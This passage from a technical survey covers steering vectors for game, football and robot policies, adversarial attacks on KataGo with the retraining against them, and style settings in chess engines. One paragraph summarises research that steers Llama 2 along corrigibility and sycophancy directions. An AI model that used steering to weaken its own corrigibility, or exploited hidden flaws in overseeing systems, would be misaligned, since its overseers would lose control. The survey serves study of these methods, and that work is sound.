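The vector no longer includes the fork, only the consequences of the choice. Adding it at the start makes the activations more like those of an agent already on the upper route. That agent goes right twice and then down, while an agent on the lower route goes right twice and then up. If the vector carries any information about moves, it probably favours down over up, which is the wrong direction at the fork. The drop from 0.43 to 0.41 would fit this, but it is well within the variation between repeats.

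*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to language models and avoids this problem. The researchers gave the model each multiple-choice question twice, once ending with the letter of the wanted answer and once with the letter of the opposite answer, and took the difference between the activations at that letter. The input already contains the choice, so the activations differ at the position where the researchers compare them. In a 13-billion-parameter model, adding a vector for corrigibility, here the willingness to accept changes made by people, raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83. Subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. However, a vector for sycophancy had almost no effect on the same kind of test.

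The cheese vector likewise came from two different inputs. The gridworld argument applies to policies that see the same input before choosing differently, but it doesn't rule out contrasts in networks with memory, because their activations at a fork may already reflect different plans.

### Weighting the gradient by return

Policy Gradient Steering instead uses the effect that a change in the activations would have on each move. It measures this with the gradient of log π(a | o), the log probability of move a given observation o, with respect to h. The gradients for "up" and "down" differ even where h is the same. The method averages them over all steps, weighted by how well things went afterwards:

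v = average of (Gₜ − b)·∇ₕ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

Gₜ is the return, the total reward from step t onwards with later rewards counting for less, and b is a baseline such as the average return. If a different policy produced the runs, each term also includes a correction for how likely the steered policy would have been to make the same move. Reinforcement learning often uses the same formula to adjust a network's weights, but here it produces a single vector.

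Suppose the agent can only go up or down at the fork, that it goes up with probability p, and that the log odds of going up are w·h for some list of numbers w. The gradient for "up" is then (1 − p)w and the gradient for "down" is −p·w. With a return of +1 for a run along the upper route and −1 for a run along the lower one, the average is

½·[(1 − p)w + p·w] = ½·w

This is the direction that makes "up" more likely, whatever p was. The contrastive method gets zero from the same two steps.

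The average also includes the later steps, and some of them work against it, since the upper run ends with a rewarded move down. These steps have little effect, because the gradient for a policy of this kind scales with one minus the probability of the move. At the fork, the agent goes up with probability 0.42 and down with probability 0.54, so the factors are 0.58 and 0.46. At the last corner, it makes the right move with probability 0.93 on one route and 0.88 on the other, so the factors are only 0.07 and 0.12.

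A KL budget sets the vector's strength. For small edits, the KL divergence between the original and the steered policy is about ½α²·vᵀFv. F is the average of the gradient of log π multiplied by its own transpose, and vᵀFv measures how quickly the move probabilities change as the activations shift along v. Setting the divergence equal to a budget ε gives

α = √(2ε / vᵀFv)

In the two-move example, suppose p is 0.43, w has length 1 and the budget is 0.1. Then vᵀFv is about 0.061 and α is about 1.81, which raises the probability of going up from 0.43 to 0.65. The exact divergence is 0.101, so the approximation works well at this size, though Poupart and colleagues warn that it may not for larger edits. In the full gridworld, the budget limits the average divergence over all the squares visited. Most of them hardly change, so the probabilities at the fork can shift by more.

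The gradient vector reached a probability of 0.82 and fine-tuning reached 0.86 at strengths that the team picked on separate validation runs. At a shared budget of 0.1, they reached 0.80 and 0.83. The vector has 32 numbers, while fine-tuning adjusts 484 weights. Fitting the vector to a single run along each route also gave 0.82. More data did not reliably help, since in another test the probability was 0.86 with 16 runs but 0.72 with 32.

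The vector is the same on every square, so it pushes the agent up even where it should go down. In the top-right corner, the version from two runs lowered the probability of moving down, towards the goal, from 0.93 to 0.75. The agent still reached the goal, but its average path grew from 4.36 to 4.51 moves.

### Forks, pins and skewers

For chess, the team steered Maia-1500, a network that predicts the moves of human players rated around 1500. They chose Lichess puzzles with three tactical motifs. In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once. In a pin, a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. In a skewer, the more valuable piece stands in front and has to move, which exposes the one behind.

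The team fitted a separate vector for each motif on 40 puzzles, with a reward of 1 for the solution and 0 for any other move. Each vector had a KL budget of 0.1. On new puzzles with its own motif, a vector raised the average log probability of the solution by 0.403, which multiplies a typical probability by about 1.5. Fine-tuning on the same puzzles raised it by 0.382. The three vectors together contain 1,152 numbers, while the three fine-tuned versions contain 663,552. The vectors also worked on the Maia networks for ratings of 1100 and 1900, but did slightly worse than the best alternative.

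When the team added all three vectors at once, the average gain rose to 0.804, so a typical probability more than doubled. Every motif gained at least 1.5 times as much from the combinations as from its own vector. Poupart and colleagues conclude that compatible objectives reinforce each other.

The combination also changed the policy much more, because the team did not rescale it. The resulting policy's KL divergence from the original was 0.689, nearly seven times the budget for one vector. By the approximation above, three vectors with unrelated effects on the policy would give about 0.3, and three identical ones about 0.9. The vectors therefore seem to overlap a lot, and each may partly encode a general preference for tactical moves. Such a preference helps on puzzles, but would make it hard to use the vectors to get more forks without more pins.

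The edit worked best early in the network. Adding a vector in only the first of the six blocks gained 0.417, compared with 0.152 in the last block. Vectors in the policy branch gained 0.093 each, but adding all three at once made the solutions less likely than without steering. The standard version adds the same number to every square of the board. A version with a separate number for each square did about half as well, possibly because forty puzzles are too few to fit so many numbers.

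These gains come from puzzles, like those of the steered Leela network, and Poupart and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure playing strength.

### A football team that passes more

Google Research Football is a simulated football game. Poupart and colleagues took four teams that other researchers had trained to play in different styles. The team in their main test, group_pressure, often wins the ball back but rarely passes.

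Steering with a vector that rewarded completed passes raised the team's average from 6.0 to 29.8 completed passes a match when it played against itself. The standard deviation between matches was 16.0, more than half the average. Attempted passes rose from 12.8 to 64.0, so the team completed slightly under half of them both with and without steering. The steered team still completed far fewer passes than the most pass-heavy of the four teams, which completed 116.0 a match without steering. Vectors fitted in matches against the other three teams also increased passing against all four opponents.

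At a similar KL divergence, a random vector gave 5.6 completed passes and fine-tuning gave 4.8. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning restricted to simpler changes in the weights, gave 32.0. Changing the weights can therefore increase passing within this KL limit, and ordinary fine-tuning might do better without the limit. The steered team's goal difference went from +0.2 to −0.4 a match, but it varied too much to show whether passing hurt the team's results.

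The result depends heavily on how much credit a move gets for later passes. A separate test varied the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.25, a pass completed three steps later counts for less than 2% of its full value, and the steered team averaged 29.8 completed passes, compared with 7.4 without steering. With a factor of 1, a move gets full credit for every later pass in the match, and the steered team averaged 7.2.

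Other requests often failed. The next table shows averages per match before and after steering. Each vector rewards the behaviour at the top of its column and comes from the team's own matches.

| Team | Completed passes | Possession regains | Shot attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| defensive_passer | 116.0 → 133.6 | 26.0 → 25.6 | 7.2 → 5.6 |
| flank_pass | 70.2 → 28.2 | 35.6 → 35.0 | 9.4 → 13.4 |
| group_pressure | 6.0 → 12.0 | 91.6 → 86.2 | 10.6 → 9.4 |
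| offensive_passer | 49.2 → 64.4 | 40.8 → 42.6 | 23.6 → 15.2 |

Possession regains barely changed. Poupart and colleagues point out that a regain is a team event, so it is hard to tell which player's action to credit. In two cases the behaviour became much less frequent. The largest drop was for flank_pass, which completed fewer than half as many passes with a vector meant to encourage them. Fitting that vector to matches of the team that passed most made the drop smaller, but flank_pass still completed only 53.0 passes, fewer than without the vector. Neither source of matches was consistently better, and Poupart and colleagues call the choice of fitting data a central challenge for steering teams. They also caution that a change in behaviour doesn't establish what a vector represents inside the network.

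### Steering robots

COAST failed in the gridworld but does much better in robotics, the field it comes from. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the method mainly to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The method uses filters that multiply each direction of activation by λ/(λ + 1/a²), where λ is how much the activations vary along that direction and a is a setting. Directions with a lot of variation pass through almost unchanged. The team built one filter from successful runs and one from failed runs, then combined them to keep what is specific to success.

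On ten simulated household tasks, COAST raised the average success rate of one model, π0.5, from 43% to 80%, using 15 runs per task to fit the filter. Contrastive activation addition reached 47%. The team used an early version of the model because the fully trained one rarely failed, which partly explains the low baseline. These tasks probably also suit the method better than the gridworld does, because a robot may fail at many points in a long movement, and its activations can differ between good and bad runs well before the outcome is settled.

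Both COAST and the gradient vector apply a fixed rule, but the right edit may change from moment to moment. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained a second policy to choose a new edit at every step. The original policy controls eight simulated quadrotors, small drones with four rotors, in a room with obstacles. It had learned by reinforcement learning to reach its goals without collisions.

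The team first trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a set of features of which only a few are active at a time. For each desired behaviour, they selected the features that correlated best with it. The steering policy gives each selected feature ℓ a multiplier m and an offset c, so that

ℓ′ = m·ℓ + c

The autoencoder turns the edited features back into activations, and the original network computes the rotor thrusts from them. The steering policy learns its edits by reinforcement learning, with a separate reward for each behaviour.

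Across 1,000 simulated settings, the edits cut the average error in following a given speed profile from 0.322 to 0.085 metres per second. The error in keeping a square formation fell from 0.280 to 0.086. In a third task, the drones had to avoid surveillance cameras, and sightings per episode fell from 3,596.6 to 1,151.3. The share of episodes without a collision, about 99% before steering, fell by 0.3 percentage points for speed, 1.0 for formation and 2.6 for cameras. The share of drones that reached their goals safely changed by at most about one percentage point in each task.

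The speed error fell mostly because the edit could change, since a fixed vector lowered it only to 0.305. The multipliers mainly preserved the original skill. With offsets alone, the formation error was nearly as low (0.096), but only 76.4% of episodes were free of collisions. Fine-tuning the original policy with the same reward and amount of experience left an error of 0.199, with 93.5% of episodes free of collisions.

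In the camera task, the original network receives no information about the cameras. The steering policy does, and its edits make the drones respond to them. In one example, cameras covered much of the room, and the drones avoided them completely, but some stopped short of their goals.

Das and colleagues also ran the formation controller on four real drones, which stayed closer together around an obstacle with the edits than without them. The method has no formal guarantee of safety or stability. Each new behaviour needs its own reward and training in a simulator, so the method requires much of the same work as retraining. Its advantage is that removing the edits restores the original policy.

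*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that a fixed change to a robot model's activations can account for much of what the model learns from reinforcement learning. The study used versions of π0.5 trained on demonstrations and then improved through reinforcement learning. The part of the model that produces movements starts from random noise and refines it in a few steps. At each step, every layer adds a list of numbers, called the shift, to its activations. The shift depends only on the step, not on the image, the instruction or the robot's progress.

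The team subtracted the original shifts from the shifts after reinforcement learning and added the differences to the original model, leaving everything else unchanged. They tried four strengths, from 0.5 to 2 times the learned difference. The table gives success rates on three LIBERO task sets and two other benchmarks.

| Tasks | Original model | Learned shift added | Best strength | After reinforcement learning | Share of the gain recovered at best strength |
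|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Goal | 82.8% | 84.4% | 88.2% | 93.6% | 50.0% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 85.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 96.6% | 60.3% |
| LIBERO Object | 95.4% | 97.6% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 89.5% |
| ManiSkill | 42.2% | 55.3% | 63.8% | 89.1% | 46.1% |
| MetaWorld | 42.8% | 59.4% | 59.4% | 69.2% | 62.9% |

The recovered shares somewhat overstate the shift's effect because they use the best of the four strengths for each benchmark. At the strength that reinforcement learning produced, the shift recovered about 15% to 63% of the gain. Doubling the shift on LIBERO Goal lowered success to 73.2%, well below the original model's rate.

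Getting these vectors required the full reinforcement-learning run, so they don't save any training. Training the vectors directly might, and there is evidence from image generation. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a frozen model with steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning improved more than either of two versions whose weights were trained by reinforcement learning.

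## KataGo: training away a known weakness

For a more lasting correction than a steering vector, a developer can start some self-play training games from positions where the unwanted behaviour appears. Developers and outside researchers have tried this on KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far above human level but misjudges one kind of position so badly that people can beat it.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which learns only from self-play with tree search, as AlphaZero does. After 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors, it was stronger than ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. KataGo's weakness is an error in its estimate of who is winning. This is not goal misgeneralisation, because KataGo plays to win, as intended.

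In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 × 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The opponent captures a group by filling all the empty points next to it, which are called its liberties.

### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second network, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own moves. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the researchers needed to run that network but not to see its weights. They began with early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they switched to a stronger version or gave KataGo more search.

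The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by luring it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues fixed this by barring KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games, and the patched KataGo was about as strong as before.

The researchers trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it found a weakness that banning any single move could not fix. The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones until KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

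The next table shows how this adversary did against KataGo without the patch. The adversary always used 600 simulations per move.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. KataGo's value estimate, unlike Leela's in the forgotten puzzles, can stay wrong until just before the ring is captured, so the search mostly averages wrong values.

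The adversary loses to amateurs. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific flaw rather than by being a better player.

People can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help during play. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, includes a win against KataGo running 100,000 simulations per move. Other players have used ring attacks to beat several other top programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

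### Why self-play leaves the error in place

Suppose White has a ring that Black could capture, but the network rates the ring as safe. In self-play, the same network guides both sides, so White doesn't defend the ring and Black rarely attacks it. When the ring survives and White wins, the result appears to confirm the estimate. To correct the estimate, the network would need to play an opponent that attacks the ring.

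Such positions are also rare. In *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack, Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to fix the error, as with Leela's forgotten puzzles.

Wu also suggests how the error arises. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer combined information only from neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a large group, the layers could pass running totals from stone to stone. That works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can travel all the way round and include the same liberties twice. A ring with six liberties might then register as having twelve and look safe.

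Wu was more than 70% confident that this account is broadly right. His evidence is that the misjudgement usually disappears when he edits the position to break the ring, even if the small group inside is still surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by one stone, one with a ring and one without. A few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. They did not edit these channels, so it is unclear whether the channels cause the error.

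Further ordinary self-play doesn't seem to help. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained two Go networks of their own and tested them against the ring adversary during training. The networks became more vulnerable to it as they became stronger.

### Retraining on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the ring attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The results of these games often depend on the ring, so they provide the training signal that ordinary self-play lacked. After about two months, Wu reported that the network's predictions had changed dramatically for many ring positions.

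The retraining worked against the known attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against KataGo with 32 simulations per move. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, another page on the project's website, the retrained network beat this adversary in 94.1% of games even without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new network, after which it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations. It still captured rings, but set them up slightly differently.

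Tseng and colleagues went on to attack later networks. Against the December 2023 version, a new ring attack won 65% of games at 4,096 simulations. This adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that retraining had left fewer weak spots, so the adversary had to target them more narrowly.

Another adversary exploited a different weakness, using what the team called the gift attack. KataGo needlessly offers two stones in a shape where it could normally recapture one. The rule against repeating an earlier board position blocks the recapture and brings a dead group of the adversary's back to life. The attack won 91% of games at 512 simulations but failed against much deeper search, since the trap is only a few moves long. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the study, Wu reports that the network's predictions in these positions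 don't change when he changes the repetition rule, which almost never matters in ordinary games.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to the training games. Against the May 2024 network, the ring attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack won none of 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 simulations and 56% at 65,536. Pelrine imitated this attack and, on the third attempt, beat the December 2023 network, which was playing with 4,096 simulations.

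### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions cover only the variants that someone has thought of. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the process by training KataGo against the current adversary, then training the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeating this nine times. In each defence round, 18% of the games were against the adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play, to preserve KataGo's general skill.

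Each new version of KataGo soon beat the adversary it was training against in more than 95% of games at 256 simulations. It also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, whose games were still in its training data. But the adversary from the ninth round, which KataGo had not yet trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 simulations and 42% at 65,536. That adversary also won 36% of games at 4,096 simulations against KataGo's own December 2023 network, which it had never played in training.

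The nine rounds of training lowered KataGo's strength by about 107 Elo points at 4,096 simulations. It was still clearly superhuman, but the version without this training won 66% of the games between the two.

### Replacing the convolutional network

If Wu's account is right, a network that can combine information from distant points in a single layer might avoid the error. Transformers can do this, so Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer to play Go entirely through self-play. It reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals.

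The transformer had the same weakness. In one position on a small 11 × 11 board, Black was winning but the network gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. Changing one stone to break the ring lowered the estimate to 1.7%, which was correct. The original adversary, without further training, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 simulations. A version trained against the transformer won 78% at 65,536 simulations.

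This result is evidence against convolution as the sole cause, but not against Wu's point that rings are too rare in training. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another architecture would help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues describe this network as more robust than a similar convolutional one but still vulnerable.

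The next table compares the defences. Compute is in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one V100 (an older Nvidia chip) running for a day. The last column includes the compute used to train the earlier adversaries that each attack built on.

| Network | Earlier attack wins | New attack wins | GPU-days of further attack training | Total attack compute relative to the network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% at 32 simulations | 47% at 4,096 | 1,155 | 13% |
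| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 | 1,098 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 | 293 | 9% |
| After nine rounds | About 3% at 300 | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 | 1,005 | 26% |
| Transformer | 2.5% at 512 | 78% at 65,536 | 409 | 467% |

The transformer's figure of 467% is so high because the network had only 563 GPU-days of training, while the original adversary had already used 2,223.

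### A correction that covers only some variants

Retraining made KataGo handle the known attacks correctly with little loss of strength, but the correction often failed on close variants. A person who knows how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all. Tseng and colleagues point out that even an amateur can stop the ring attacks in their examples almost every time, by capturing the small group inside before losing the ring.

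Wu argues that there are an enormous number of distinct ring positions. The ring may be large or small and may or may not enclose a safe eye, the inner group may be alive or dead, and both may be in capturing races with other groups. Ordinary self-play explores many similar fights without rings, but the network doesn't apply enough of what it learns from them to fights with rings. He expects any given adversary to find and exploit one or two of the remaining flaws, leaving many others undiscovered.

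Targeted retraining has worked better on a narrower problem. Early versions of KataGo misplayed a complicated opening called the flying dagger, and the developers fixed this by adding positions from it to the training games. Tseng and colleagues did not have those positions when they trained their transformer. It developed the same weakness and lost to the professional Ryan Li when he played that opening, but won after he agreed to avoid it. The opening is a fairly specific sequence, so examples can cover a much larger share of its variations than of all possible rings.

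In CoinRun, too, moving the coin in a small share of training levels prevented most of the problem. That agent may only have needed to use a coin it could already see, whereas KataGo may need a more complex way of counting liberties. If so, learning separate fixes for the rings in its training games may be easier than learning the general method. This would explain the results, but no one has tested it directly.

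### Did the defences make attacks more expensive?

*Beyond the Board* partly defends the retraining on the grounds that new attacks need more compute than an attack on the original KataGo. The evidence is strongest for deep search. Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against the KataGo from the nine-round experiment, without using the intermediate versions. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% and 5% at 4,096, where the original adversary had beaten the undefended KataGo 97% of the time.

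Attacks on shallow search did not require more compute than before. One of the two new adversaries was winning more than 60% of games at 256 simulations after 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original adversary needed to learn to beat the undefended network.

The attack on the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days in total, 65% more than the original attack. But the compute used to train KataGo had nearly doubled in the meantime, so the attack's compute fell slightly relative to KataGo's, from 10% to 9%. Someone who already had the May 2023 adversary needed only the last 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the network.

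Defending against a known attack takes less compute than training a new adversary. Across the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, if researchers can find ways to generate them with less compute. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which may expose errors that two copies of one network share.

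Their tests end with the May 2024 network. In 2026, KataGo's developers released a new network design based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that the new design plays better and misreads complicated fights less often. It does not describe any test against an adversary trained to beat the new network. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues built also played well, but not against an adversary trained to beat it.

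## Changing the style and strength of chess and Go engines

Retraining KataGo on ring positions was meant to make it win more often. Users also want other things from a game engine, such as a quicker win, a sharper opening or an opponent they can beat. Developers have built settings for some of these, and most of the settings depend on an input or output built into the network before training.

### Why a winning program gives points away

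In Go, the player with more points wins, and AlphaZero's reward for a win is +1 whether the margin is half a point or fifty. Suppose the program is ahead and has two candidate moves. One leads to a two-point win 99% of the time, and the other leads to a 20-point win 98% of the time. The program picks the first move. A series of such choices looks careless to a person watching, because the program gives up points it could have kept.

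Once several moves win almost every time, their Q values are nearly equal, and the choice between them depends mostly on the network's prior. The prior comes from earlier searches that didn't account for the margin either, so nothing in its training favours the larger win.

Chess has no margin of victory, but a win can take 40 moves or 140. In won positions, Leela Chess Zero sometimes "shuffles", moving pieces back and forth without finishing the game. According to a post in *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly*, a discussion on the TalkChess forum, the scoring causes this, and Leela would learn to checkmate earlier if a win in 100 moves earned 1 point, a win in 90 moves 1.1 and a win in 80 moves 1.2.

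The post calls this a chess variant, and an example shows why. Suppose a loss scores −1 point and there are no draws. A 99% chance of winning in 100 moves and a 90% chance of winning in 80 moves are then both worth 0.98 points on average, so the program would accept a 10% risk of losing to save 20 moves.

### KataGo's score term

KataGo's search adds a smaller reward for points to the reward for winning. If x is the final lead, Wu defines the total as

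sign(x) + c·(2/π)·arctan((x − x₀)/b)

Here sign(x) is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, b is the width of the board, and c sets how much points matter. Before each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the lead its network predicts for the current position. The arctan curve is steepest at x₀ and flattens on both sides, so it rewards the search most for small, likely improvements on that lead.

In KataGo's main training run, c was 0.5 for the first two days and 0.4 after that. With c = 0.4, a 19 × 19 board and a predicted lead of 20 points, a certain win by 20 is worth 1 and a certain win by 25 is worth 1.066. KataGo would accept up to about a 2.9% risk of losing by one point to try for the larger win. Moving x₀ with the lead preserves the incentive to gain points in lopsided games. If x₀ stayed at zero, extending a 40-point lead by five points would add only 0.011.

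This term affects both training and play. KataGo maximises the total in its self-play searches, and the policy learns from the visit counts of those searches, so the network itself learns to assign higher probability to moves that gain points. Wu introduced the term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap play.

The term needs a network that predicts the score. Wu added outputs for the final score and the final owner of each point on the board, and found that training on them made learning noticeably more efficient. An ownership error points to a particular area of the board, while a single win or loss gives little information about where a game went wrong.

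Komi, the compensation that White receives for moving second, gives users another way to ask for a bigger win. KataGo's network takes komi as an input. If a user raises it by ten points, Black must lead by ten more points on the board to win. The network can handle different komi values because it was trained on them. Komi was between 4 and 10 points in most training games and came from a much wider range in 5% of them. Another 5% of games gave Black free extra moves at the start. Wu thinks these variations had little effect on KataGo's overall strength. Almost all other large reproductions of AlphaZero in Go used fixed rules and board sizes.

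### Leela's moves-left setting

Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced a "moves left head", an extra network output that predicts how long the game will last. The developers hoped it would let the search take shorter routes to a win. They also planned to use it when generating training games, so that later networks might learn to avoid aimless shuffling without help from the search.

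The current setting applies during the search. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, the engine adds a bonus to a position's score if it shortens a game Leela is winning or prolongs one it is losing. The maximum bonus is 0.03 by default on a scale from −1 to +1, which equals 1.5 percentage points of winning chance if there are no draws. Leela Chess Zero raised the maximum to 0.1, or 5 percentage points, for a championship final against Stockfish.

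The cap keeps the trade-off much smaller than in the forum post's scoring scheme. But the bonus works only with networks that have the extra output, so in 2020 the developers had to start training new ones.

### Draws and contempt

Since 2019, Leela's network has predicted separate chances of a win (W), a draw (D) and a loss (L) instead of a single expected score. The search can therefore give draws a value of its own choosing, d:

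Q = W − L + d·D

Suppose a quiet move has a 20% chance of winning and a 75% chance of drawing, and a sharp move has a 30% chance of winning and a 45% chance of drawing. With the usual draw score of d = 0, the quiet move scores 0.15 and the sharp one 0.05. In an Armageddon game, where a draw counts as a win for Black, White should use d = −1. The quiet move then scores −0.60 and the sharp one −0.40, so the search selects the sharp move.

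AlphaZero's chess network could not support this setting because it outputs a single value for each position. A value of 0 can mean a certain draw or equal chances of winning and losing, and no search setting can recover which one it means.

Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) reports that the draw setting disappointed the developers because it had little effect on which openings Leela chose. They had also tried a training run of only Armageddon games, but its results suffered because White is too unlikely to beat a strong modern engine from the normal starting position.

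The 2023 version added contempt, a setting for games in which one side is stronger. The user enters a rating and a rating difference, and the engine adjusts the network's win, draw and loss probabilities to suit those players. A risky position that is objectively slightly worse may then score better, because a weaker opponent is more likely to make a mistake in it. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, in *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, gives the example of asking for opening ideas as White against an opponent rated 400 points lower. Leela plays more sharply as the rating gap grows.

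Contempt changes Leela's values but not its policy. As in the two-move example, a short search mostly follows the policy and a longer one follows the values, so contempt has more effect the longer Leela searches. The developers therefore advise letting the search run for at least 10,000 nodes.

The downside depends on whether the assumption about the opponent is true. For opening preparation, the developers suggest a setting halfway between realistic and objective evaluation, and warn that higher values gradually lead to overplay. They also tried contempt in games where Leela starts without some of its pieces. Leela played reasonably even without a rook and a knight, but poorly without a bishop.

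### Why a weakened engine doesn't play like a weaker person

Entering a low rating in Leela's contempt settings does not make it play at that level. The developers point out that its predictions of the result become more realistic, but its search still finds tactics far beyond a player with that rating.

One way to weaken an engine is to make it play a random move on, say, 5% of its turns. It is then as likely to miss a simple recapture as a ten-move combination, whereas a weak human player usually sees the recapture and rarely sees the combination. A milder method is to draw moves in proportion to how often the search visited them, as AlphaZero does in training. The errors then occur in positions where the visits are spread over several moves, which are not necessarily the positions people find difficult.

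Reducing the search makes an engine calculate less but leaves its network's judgement intact. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaZero's chess network loses about 1,000 Elo points when it plays without search. Play also becomes uneven. Leela's network alone draws on patterns from millions of games for its ordinary moves, but it can miss a forced checkmate in two moves that starts with a sacrifice. Even with plenty of search, KataGo can still lose ring-shaped groups of stones that an amateur would save.

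Each of the Maia networks predicts the moves of human players at one rating level, so users choose a level by choosing a network. Zahavy and colleagues note that Maia can play in different human styles and at various levels, though it is not optimised for strength. A network that predicts well should make mistakes roughly where people at that rating make them. Adding a long tree search would probably undo this by correcting many of the mistakes the network has learned to copy.

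### A skill vector in a chess language model

A single network trained on human games can also play at an adjustable level of skill. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models only to predict the next character in the text of 16 million Lichess games, without giving them the board or the rules. The larger model, with 16 layers, plays legal moves 99.8% of the time.

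Strong and weak players choose different moves, so a model that estimates the players' skill can predict the next move better. Karvonen found that a probe on a trained model could distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a network with random weights.

To make a skill vector, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. The models then played 5,000 games in each condition against Stockfish 16's lowest level, rated roughly 1300. In half the conditions, the games began after 20 random moves. The table gives win rates, counting a draw as half a win.

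| Model and start | No vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Adding the vector raises the larger model's Elo rating by about 23 points in games with the normal start and 232 in games with a random one. Subtracting it lowers the rating by about 490 points in games with the normal start.

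The large gain after random moves probably comes from restoring ability the model already had. Random moves look like those of bad players, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. A model that predicts what bad players do next will itself play badly, and the vector counteracts the tendency to predict such moves. There was less ability to restore in games from the normal starting position.

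The drop from subtracting the vector is harder to interpret because some of it may come from damage to the model. Karvonen kept the share of legal moves above 98% in every condition, but at 98%, more than half of 40-move games would include at least one illegal attempt. The study also didn't check whether the weakened model makes the same mistakes as weak human players.

The same subtraction of averages works here because the earlier moves in the text already show how good the players are. It failed in the gridworld, where the agent saw an identical board before choosing either route. Representing skill is much less useful to a network trained by self-play, because both sides of each game are the same program and AlphaZero's input covers only the last eight positions. A comparable vector may therefore not exist.

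### Teaching a habit through the search

A developer can also add a preference to the search during self-play and hope that the network learns it. In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the preference remains when the search no longer includes it. They trained small AlphaZero-style programs on Go and on 9 × 9 Gomoku, in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins.

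A handwritten module gives each move a tactical score r, up to 1,000. In Gomoku it rewards completing or blocking rows of stones, and in Go it rewards capturing a group or rescuing one with a single liberty left. It also marks some moves as forcing, meaning that they are urgent. The softer version of the intervention multiplies each move's prior by eᵇ and rescales the total to 1, where

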